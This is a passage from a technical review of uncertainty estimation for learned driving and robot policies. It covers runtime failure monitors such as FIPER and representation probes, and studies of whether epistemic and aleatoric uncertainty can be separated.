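An output standard deviation did best in this comparison. The ensemble's score is the variance of its networks' steering angles, which ranks moments in the same order as their standard deviation. But the networks were trained with squared error, so none of them predicted a σ, and the study doesn't show how well a single network's σ would have done.

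### Action entropy and input novelty together

The spread across samples from one generative planner is harder to interpret, because it can be large when several different actions are good. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a monitor that replaces the variance with entropy and adds a check for unfamiliar inputs. The tests used robot arms and a mobile robot instead of cars, but the policies were diffusion and flow-matching models similar to those in recent driving planners.

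FIPER draws a batch of planned action sequences for the current input. For each future time step, it sorts the planned positions into bins along each dimension and computes the entropy of the resulting distribution, then adds up the entropies over the plan. Treating the steps separately avoids estimating the entropy of entire sequences, which would take far too many samples, but the score therefore ignores how the steps depend on each other.

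The novelty check uses random network distillation. It needs two small networks. One, the target g, has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor f, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on observations O from successful runs. The novelty score is the distance between them:

s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

The target's outputs are meaningless and serve only as something for the predictor to learn. The predictor learns to match them well only for the kinds of input in its training data, so the two networks tend to differ on an unfamiliar input. In FIPER, both networks take the output of the policy's encoder as input, so the score measures how unusual that encoding is rather than how unusual the pixels are. Computing the score takes only one extra run of two small networks.

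FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. It requires both because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can be uncertain for a while in a run that ends well. The thresholds came from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

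| Task | Action entropy | Input novelty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Combining the signals raised the average from 0.74 to 0.78, but most of that gain came from the chair-pushing task. Without that task, the average would be 0.73 for entropy alone and 0.74 for the combination. Entropy alone therefore seems to work almost as well as the combination in the simulated tasks. The chair result is weak evidence for the combination because it comes from one robot pushing one kind of chair.

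The best of the four rival methods, a novelty score that Xu and colleagues had developed, averaged 0.69. In their experiments it was the most consistent of nine. The two studies used mostly different tasks, so the ranking of signals may depend a good deal on the robot's task.

FIPER's accuracy of 0.78 also came with many false alarms. It caught 91 per cent of failures but flagged 35 per cent of successful runs. That version set a separate threshold for each time step from the scores of successful runs at that step, and the conformal guarantee does not cover this method. If a successful run has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold at each of 20 independent steps, it has a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once. A version with a proper conformal band had the same accuracy, but it caught 72 per cent of failures and flagged 16 per cent of successful runs. It also raised its alarms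 later, after 47 per cent of the maximum run length instead of 30 per cent.

Even the 16 per cent was higher than the calibration aimed for, since the results are averaged over ten target rates from 1 to 10 per cent. This is probably because the test included successful runs in unfamiliar conditions, to which the guarantee does not apply. The real tasks also had only ten calibration runs, too few for the simple four-step rule to guarantee any target below 10 per cent.

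The results depended on the time window used for the scores. Alarms based on a single time step flagged most of the successful runs. Adding up the scores from the start of the run made some methods more accurate but much slower to raise an alarm, mainly because failed runs last longer and so accumulate a higher total. A driving study could make the same mistake by comparing total uncertainty between drives of different lengths.

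On a road, requiring both signals would remove many false alarms at familiar junctions, where the planned paths spread out but the input is ordinary. It would also suppress some important alarms, such as when a planner confidently follows the old white lines through roadworks. The input novelty may be high there, but the entropy is low, so the combined alarm stays off. FIPER can also raise an alarm when either signal exceeds its threshold. With the thresholds from the best combined version, that rule caught every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of successful runs. With a stricter constant threshold, it caught 93 per cent of failures and flagged 57 per cent of successful runs.

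The paper argues against using the variance of the sampled actions, but doesn't include that variance among the four rival methods in its main comparison. Xu and colleagues did not include it among their scores either, and they left out ensembles because of the compute required. There is a good argument that entropy should beat the standard deviation for a generative planner, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

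### Choosing between policies with recorded drives

Uncertainty can also help predict which of several policies will drive best, before any of them drives on the road. The usual method is to compare each policy's outputs with an expert's on recorded drives, but a small average error does not guarantee good driving. If two policies have the same average steering error, but one makes its errors on empty straights and the other at busy junctions, the second will probably crash more.

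Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tried to correct this by giving more weight to errors at uncertain moments. They multiplied each error by uᵞ, where u is the variance of the policy's outputs across dropout passes and γ controls how strongly u affects the weight. They then averaged the results and combined several types of error. To test the measure, they ran 82 versions of one driving system on the Longest6 simulator routes. The versions differed in their image-processing networks, inputs, amounts of training and rates of dropout while driving.

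The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, 0.08 higher than the best earlier measure. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, was 48 per cent instead of 37. When an ensemble supplied the variance, the correlation rose to 0.80 and the share explained to 64 per cent. This agrees with Grewal and colleagues' finding that ensembles give a better signal than dropout.

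The test may be flawed because some of the 82 versions differed in how much dropout they used while driving. More dropout may both worsen the driving and increase the variance, which would create a correlation automatically. This is less of a worry because Aich and colleagues also took the weights from one fixed network and applied them to all 82 versions, and the correlation was still 0.67 with a briefly trained network and 0.73 with a fully trained one. If one network's variance works as well for the other versions as their own does, it probably reflects how hard a scene is for all of them rather than gaps in one policy's knowledge.

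The results on real vehicles were mixed. The weighted error predicted performance best in short, staged scenes with a small robot car. On longer outdoor routes with a radio-controlled car, it best predicted whether the car finished, but the unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

This measure cannot be used as an alarm because computing the error requires the expert's action. The study used output variance only as a weight and did not test whether the average variance alone would rank the policies, so it does not show how much the errors and the variance each contributed.

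### Failure rates from low to high uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play* (October 2026) has the largest sample of the studies here. It placed simulated vehicles in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes that the policy had not trained on, computed the policy's dropout-based uncertainty for about 113,000 vehicles, and sorted them by uncertainty into ten equal groups. The share of vehicles that collided, left the road or failed to finish rose steadily from 1.01 per cent in the least uncertain group to 14.96 per cent in the most uncertain.

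This is strong evidence that the uncertainty score contains information about failure, but the score is less impressive as an alarm. The separate rates of collision, leaving the road and not finishing add up to an overall failure rate of at most about 3.6 per cent. At that rate, an alarm for the most uncertain tenth would catch roughly 40 per cent of all failures, and 85 per cent of the vehicles it flagged would not have failed.

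The study also converted the uncertainty into a probability of failure. The predicted and observed failure rates differed by 1.4 percentage points on average, a calibration error of 0.014. When failures are this rare, predicting the overall failure rate for every vehicle would also give an error close to zero, without distinguishing dangerous scenes from safe ones, so the meaningful result is the spread from 1 to 15 per cent.

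The groups consist of whole episodes, so the figures don't show how long before a failure the uncertainty rose. The study compared the uncertainty only with the failure rate, not with any other signal. Busy scenes probably have both more uncertainty and more collisions, so a count of nearby vehicles might produce a similar pattern. The policy chose among 91 combinations of steering and acceleration, and the study didn't measure the standard deviation of steering or throttle.

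Adding dropout to this system's ordinary self-play policy reduced the share of successful drives from 99.29 to 98.50 per cent. The new training method more than made up for this, reaching 99.41 per cent, but a team that adds dropout only to obtain an uncertainty signal should check whether it makes the car drive worse.

### A probe of the policy's internal representations

All the signals so far work without examples of failure. Liang and colleagues tested what happens if a monitor can learn from failures. Their Structured Representation Probe leaves the driving policy unchanged and reads the lists of numbers with which it represents other road users, the car itself and the road. A linear formula turns each of these lists into a risk score ℓ, and the probe combines the N scores at one moment as

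g = log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓₙ))

This average gives more weight to high scores. If nine objects score 0 and one scores 5, the ordinary average is 0.5 but g is 2.8, so one dangerous car raises g substantially even when the other nine are harmless. The probe has fewer than 2,500 adjustable numbers and added at most 2.7 per cent to the policy's running time.

Liang and colleagues trained a probe for each of three driving policies on 132 simulated routes, used 44 more to set thresholds, and tested on another 44. The main alternative was temporal consistency, a score based on changes in the policy's recent plans and controls. The table shows each method's AUC for predicting failures in the next two seconds, followed by the share of failures caught and the average warning time at the thresholds set before the test.

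| Policy | AUC, probe | AUC, consistency | Caught, probe | Caught, consistency | Warning, probe | Warning, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 43.7% | 60.1% | 0.62 s | 0.71 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 76.5% | 55.7% | 1.16 s | 0.73 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 81.2% | 69.8% | 1.40 s | 1.07 s |

The probe had the higher AUC for all three policies, but on DriveTransformer it caught fewer failures and warned later. The AUC counts every moment, so a signal can score higher without catching more failures if it stays high for more of the two seconds before the ones it already catches. The driver, however, benefits mainly from the first alert.

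The choice of threshold also affected the results. When Liang and colleagues instead used the test routes to set thresholds so that each method flagged at most 5 per cent of ordinary moments, the two methods caught almost the same share of DriveTransformer's failures, and the probe warned slightly earlier. With thresholds fixed in advance, the probe flagged about one percentage point more ordinary moments than temporal consistency did for every policy. The probe still did worse on DriveTransformer, and the extra flags may explain part of its advantage on the other two policies.

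Some of the probe's advantage may also come from being trained on failures rather than from the internal representations. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the temporal-consistency features, the AUC on DriveTransformer rose from 0.715 to 0.791, about two-thirds of the way to the probe's. The same training didn't raise the AUC for the other two policies, so the internal representations seem to add something there.

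The probes kept much of their accuracy on 220 new routes, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. However, an update to the policy would probably require new recordings of failures.

No method in this comparison sampled several outputs for one input and measured their standard deviation. Temporal consistency comes closest, because it resembles the standard deviation of recent commands over a time window. Its AUCs of 0.72 to 0.81 roughly indicate how well that low-compute measure might perform, but they don't show how well the spread of a generative planner's samples or an ensemble's outputs would perform.

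## How far ignorance and noise can be separated

In theory, the variance of an ensemble's means measures only lack of knowledge, and the average of its predicted variances measures only noise. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the subject, teaches this split and calls disagreement between models "by definition epistemic uncertainty". Driving research relies on the split too; for example, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adds an aleatoric and an epistemic part to get the total uncertainty of a vehicle's predicted path. But both parts come from trained networks, whose mistakes can end up in the wrong part.

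### Shared error that looks like noise

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are bound to be incomplete. They define epistemic uncertainty broadly, as every gap between a network's prediction and the truth that more data, a better network or better training could close. Some of these gaps vary at random from one trained network to the next, while others are systematic and are known in statistics as bias. Bias can arise because a network is too simple to represent what good drivers do. Even a flexible network may consistently miss a sharp change in steering, because training methods that prevent overfitting also favour smooth functions.

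The next step concerns the Gaussian likelihood loss. If a network's mean is wrong, the variance that fits the data best is, on average,

E[σ̂²(x)] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

where σ²(x) is the true noise, f(x) is the correct mean and f̂(x) is the network's mean. The squared error of the mean is epistemic by the definition above, but the network outputs it as part of the noise. If all the networks share the error, it adds nothing to the variance of their means.

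Suppose the right steering angle in a certain bend is 5°, and good drivers' angles vary around it with a variance of 1 square degree. Every network in an ensemble outputs about 2°. The networks hardly disagree, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero. The average recorded angle is 3° from the networks' mean, so the mean squared distance of the recorded angles from that mean is 1 + 3² = 10 square degrees. The expected loss is lowest, at 1.65, when the predicted variance σ² is 10, compared with 5.0 when σ² is 1. The ensemble's estimates are therefore 10 square degrees for noise and close to zero for ignorance, when the correct figures are 1 and 9.

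The total variance of 10 is still right, so an alarm based on the total standard deviation, 3.2°, would correctly treat the bend as risky. An alarm based on disagreement would not go off. A rule that selects training data by disagreement would also skip the bend, although better training there could remove nine-tenths of the expected squared error. The training data did not contain the roadworks with the shifted lane, and neither part of the total included the error there.

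The formula assumes that the network's errors in training are as large as its errors on new drives. A network that has memorised its training recordings makes only small errors on them, so its σ can be too small instead. Jiménez and colleagues also point out that the weighted loss of Seitzer and colleagues does not change the formula. The loss can make the mean more accurate, but any remaining error in the mean still counts as noise.

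An experiment on an artificial curve showed how errors caused by ignorance can be attributed to noise. The left side of the curve oscillates quickly and has almost no noise, while the right side is simple but noisy. On the left, an ensemble of ten networks fit the curve poorly, yet the networks disagreed little and predicted far too much noise. With 100 training points, the typical spread of their predicted means was about 0.08, compared with an average bias of 0.15. Increasing the data from 50 to 500 points reduced the disagreement, but the predictions on the left remained wrong.

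One can object to the definition at the start of the argument. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on chatbots and other language-model agents, describes two schools of thought about a straight line fitted to curved data. One counts the misfit as aleatoric, because no amount of data would remove it while the model remains a straight line, and the other counts it as epistemic, because a better model would remove it. On the first view, if this type of network could never learn the bend, some of the 9 square degrees would count as noise. But an engineer can replace the network, and would want to know that doing so would help.

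### The effect of limited data

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that an ensemble measures only some of the random variation between networks. Let D be the set of recordings and γ the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The law of total variance splits the variation in a network's mean μ(x) into

Var[μ(x)] = E_D[Var_γ(μ(x))] + Var_D[E_γ(μ(x))]

The first term on the right is the variation between networks trained on the same recordings. The second is the variation that would come from collecting another set of recordings of the same size. The members of an ordinary ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement estimates only the first term.

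To measure both terms, the researchers used 1.2 million New York taxi trips and predicted the logarithm of each trip's duration. They split the trips into 100 sets and trained five networks on each. The variance across all 500 networks averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random choices in training. An ensemble trained on a dataset of the same size gave a variance of 0.0083, or 64 per cent of the full variance. Resampling the data for each member did not increase the ensemble's variance, which was 0.0082.

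This shortfall matters if the signal has to be correct in degrees, but less if it only has to rank scenes. On the artificial curve, the two terms were strongly correlated across inputs, so adding the missing one might barely change the ranking. On the taxi data, the ensemble's average noise estimate was almost identical to the reference value, but this is weak evidence against the bias problem. The reference came from similar networks trained on all the data, so it would share any bias that more data did not remove.

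Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately on held-out data and treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. The second recommendation suits ensembles better than some other methods. For example, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws whole sets of weights from an approximate distribution over plausible networks, gave an estimate of 0.1148 on the taxi data, nine times the reference variance.

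### Estimates that rise and fall together

Kirchhof and colleagues collected evidence that the two estimates tend to rank inputs similarly, which would be unexpected if they measured different things. Their main example is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which splits the uncertainty of image classifiers into average entropy, the aleatoric estimate, and mutual information, the epistemic one. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two estimates from an ensemble were almost perfectly correlated. Across twelve methods, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order. As a result, the aleatoric estimates were about as good at detecting unfamiliar images as the epistemic ones, and the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as the aleatoric ones.

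Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a classifier also has less experience of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The same images can therefore yield two distinct signals, but the distance score had an unfair advantage at detecting unfamiliar images. It was the only method that the researchers had trained on the same kind and severity of image corruption as in the test, and its lead disappeared when they made the corruption stronger.

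The same pattern could arise in driving. Busy junctions may be both noisier and rarer in the recordings than straight roads, so the two estimates could be highly correlated without either being wrong. The second estimate would then add little to a ranking of scenes. This may be more common with larger networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow, leaving total uncertainty almost entirely aleatoric.

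### Fourteen methods and several tests

An epistemic estimate can do well on one test and badly on another. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, July 2026) compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled. The spread of these labels served as the true noise, so the researchers could calculate each prediction's regret, which is its expected error minus that of the best possible prediction. In the steering example, with squared error, the regret is 9 and the total expected error is 10.

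They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified images with high regret. They then ranked them on detecting unfamiliar images, choosing training data and finding images with high total error. The table gives the correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others. The first column of numbers compares two repeats of the regret test to show how stable it was.

| Data | Repeat of the regret test | Unfamiliar images | Choosing training data | Total error |
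|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 0.93 | 0.18 or 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Specialist image sets (median) | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Faces labelled with apparent age | 0.92 | 0.64 or 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

Where two numbers appear, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and the second is for very different ones. The median for the specialist sets excludes three of the eight sets, on which the regret ranking was unstable.

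The method that best identified regret was therefore often not the best at detecting unfamiliar images or choosing data. Even when the researchers used the true regret to choose images for labelling, the specialist classifiers ended up about as accurate as with random selection, or less accurate. On the faces, the true regret did beat random selection, but standard scores generally did better still. The most useful recording to label is the one that most improves a driving network across all its driving. The network may be badly wrong in a scene that occurs once in a million kilometres, but correcting that mistake would hardly change its average error.

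A high total error and a high regret call for different actions by the car. A car that stops avoids the whole expected error, including the part due to noise. A handover to an ideal driver avoids only the regret, because the ideal driver faces the same noise. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, to limit both quantities while accepting as many predictions as possible, a system should rank inputs by

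(1 − λ)A + λE

where A is the true noise, E is the true regret and λ is between ½ and 1. At ½ this ranks inputs by total error, and at 1 by regret alone.

Good separate estimates of A and E are therefore worth having in principle, but in practice separate estimates helped little. On the two specialist datasets where total error and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4 and 9 per cent closer to the optimum than its best single estimate. On most of the other datasets, the two true quantities ranked images too similarly to test whether separation helps. True noise and true regret had a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. A high correlation between a method's estimates may therefore reflect the data, as Paplhám and colleagues argue against Mucsányi and colleagues.

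### A regression test with known answers

In August 2026, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested the split on regression, where the output is a number, as it is for steering. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the outputs themselves, from random functions with known noise. This let them calculate which functions remained plausible after a method had seen its training data. They define the true epistemic uncertainty at an input as

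Var[f(x)] + (f̄(x) − ŷ(x))²

where the variance is over the plausible functions, f̄(x) is their average and ŷ(x) is the method's prediction. If the plausible angles in the bend average 5° with a variance of 0.5, and the network outputs 2°, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 square degrees. Unlike the variance of an ensemble's means, this quantity includes the shared error.

They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, repeating each task ten times. The tasks combined the datasets with three kinds of random function, four patterns of noise and two levels of data coverage. Across methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the first term of the formula more closely than the sum of both terms, which supports the claim that these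 estimates miss bias. The two best methods were based on Gaussian processes.

The results also suggest that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are less correlated in regression than in image classification. For an ordinary ensemble, the estimates had a correlation of 0.36, while the true uncertainties for its predictions had a correlation of about 0.26. With epistemic uncertainty limited to the variance of the plausible functions, the true correlation averaged 0.42 across the benchmark. The estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with Monte Carlo dropout and 1.00 with one method based on decision trees. But a low correlation did not guarantee accuracy, and the methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates.

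Another experiment shows how much the result of a test with unfamiliar inputs depends on which inputs are chosen. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wines, then tested how well the epistemic estimates distinguished red wines from new white ones. Most methods did this easily, and the ordinary ensemble had an AUC of 0.97. The researchers then matched the red and white wines by their distance from the training data. The ensemble's AUC fell to 0.67, still the best of all the methods, while the two that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best scored only 0.55 and 0.53. A driving team that tests its signal only on snow could overlook a similar weakness on scenes that combine familiar objects in an unfamiliar way.

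The framework's artificial functions may be smoother than the relation between a camera image and a steering angle, and its datasets are tables with no images. Methods also did better on families of functions that resembled their own assumptions, although the overall ranking was fairly stable. The numbers therefore don't show how accurate the methods would be in a car.

### Separate estimates for text

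Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty seem to measure different things when they learn from different information. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then computes its final answer from them. Their system, CREDENCE, predicts the concepts with five output branches and uses the variance across the branches as epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on how much human labellers disagreed about each concept, estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

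In one version of CREDENCE tested on restaurant reviews, the epistemic estimate correlated at 0.29 with the system's errors, against 0.19 for a comparable ensemble. The aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.79 with human disagreement, against 0.36 for the best alternative. Without the separate output, the aleatoric correlation also fell to 0.36, but the epistemic correlation hardly changed. Most of the gain in the aleatoric estimate therefore came from the extra labels.

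The researchers then divided the reviews into four groups at the median of each estimate.

| | Low aleatoric | High aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic | 78.8% correct | 85.7% correct |
| High epistemic | 56.6% correct | 65.3% correct |

Accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower where epistemic uncertainty was high, but 7 to 9 points higher where aleatoric uncertainty was high. Adding the two uncertainties together would therefore have combined a sign of lower accuracy with a sign of higher accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest collecting more data for the group with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty, and sending the group with low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty to a human reviewer.

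The two estimates also selected different predictions to correct. When the researchers replaced the five most uncertain concept predictions with the correct values, accuracy rose by 18.7 percentage points if they selected the predictions by aleatoric uncertainty and by 6.4 points if they selected them by epistemic uncertainty. They attribute the gap to people disagreeing most about the concepts that matter for the final rating. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because the paper lists only four concepts for these reviews. The accuracies in the table are better evidence that the distinction is useful.

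Training the two outputs separately does not guarantee that each measures the kind of uncertainty it is named for. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) developed a related system whose two outputs share no trainable weights. The correlation between the estimates was about zero, compared with over 0.7 in the other methods they tested. But the epistemic output learns from prediction errors, and ambiguous labels cause errors even in a perfect model. The researchers acknowledge that the design only prevents the two outputs from influencing each other in training, and that what each one measures has to be tested separately.

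A driving team could get the equivalent of several human labels by recording many drivers at the same places. In the bend where the correct steering angle is 5°, the drivers' steering would have a variance of about 1 square degree, while the network's σ² is 10. The difference of 9 would reveal the shared error that did not show up as disagreement. Comparing the drivers' average angle with the network's mean would show the same error and its direction. This is practical only where many drivers pass in similar conditions, and traffic would add differences between drives that are unrelated to the drivers' choices.

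### Defining uncertainty by the decision

An inaccurate estimate of uncertainty can still help in choosing training data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* examines mutual information as an estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data. The estimate was often far off in simple problems where the correct answer can be calculated, and total entropy was a better estimate in some of the experiments the paper reviews. Yet choosing training data by mutual information produced more accurate models than choosing it by total entropy. The proposed explanation is that mutual information more closely tracks how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. This matters more than the long-run reduction because labels are usually added a few at a time.

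The paper proposes defining uncertainty through a decision instead of asking how much of it is aleatoric. An engineer specifies the possible actions and a loss for each outcome. The system uses its predictions to find the action with the lowest expected loss, and that expected loss is the uncertainty. If the action is to output a single steering angle and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to output a whole distribution and the loss is the negative log-probability it gave to what happened, the uncertainty is the entropy.

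For the fallen branch with two groups of steering angles at ±10°, the squared-error loss gives an uncertainty of 100.25 square degrees. If the loss is instead 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the uncertainty is close to zero, because steering at +10° almost certainly avoids the branch. This is a better guide to whether the car needs help. If each side has a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe because of a hidden cyclist, the uncertainty rises to 0.02. Adding a third action, such as stopping with a loss of 0.01 for the delay, would lower it to 0.01.

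Collecting more data is another part of the decision. The reducible part of the uncertainty is how much the expected loss would fall, on average, after collecting a specified amount of data in a specified way. Whether the dry-road policy's uncertainty on snow is reducible therefore depends on which recordings the engineers plan to add.

Shared error remains a problem under this definition because the system calculates the expected loss from its own predictions, so a network that is confidently wrong still has a low uncertainty. Estimating the value of new data also requires a model to predict what those data will contain, which is hardest in unfamiliar conditions. The paper warns that uncertainty alone does not show whether a model can be trusted, and calls for tests against outside data. An engineer also has to choose the losses, and the result may change considerably if a collision counts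 as 1,000 times worse than a delay instead of 100 times.

### From image labels to steering

The high correlations reported by Mucsányi and colleagues came from classifiers and probably exaggerate the problem for steering. In classification, the same probabilities supply the estimates of both ignorance and noise. If one network gives "left" a probability of 99 per cent and a second gives it 50 per cent, they disagree, but the second network's higher entropy also raises the noise estimate. Five networks that output μ and σ separately can disagree by several degrees while each predicts little noise, so the correlation of 0.36 in the regression benchmark is more relevant to them. Policies that choose among steering classes, or among fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, are closer to the image classifiers.

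The bias argument applies directly to steering and throttle, because Jiménez and colleagues derived it for regression with the Gaussian likelihood loss. But an ensemble trained with squared error has no σ that could absorb an error its members share, so that error does not appear in any of its uncertainty estimates.

The ranking results are harder to transfer to driving. Paplhám and colleagues' age-estimation task is the closest to steering because its answers lie on a numerical scale. In that task, the regret ranking agreed moderately with the ranking for unfamiliar inputs. None of these experiments let a network drive, so none includes the feedback in which a steering error changes the network's next input. The experiments also didn't test diffusion planners.

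To check its own ensemble, a team can first compute the rank correlation between the average σ² and the variance of the means on held-out drives. If this is above about 0.9, the two signals will flag nearly the same scenes. The team can then retrain the ensemble on a quarter of the recordings and compare both signals on the same drives. The variance of the means should rise, most of all in rare scenes, while the average σ² should stay roughly constant. If σ² also rises, it probably reflects some ignorance as well as noise in the retrained ensemble, and it may do so in the original ensemble wherever the training data are sparse.
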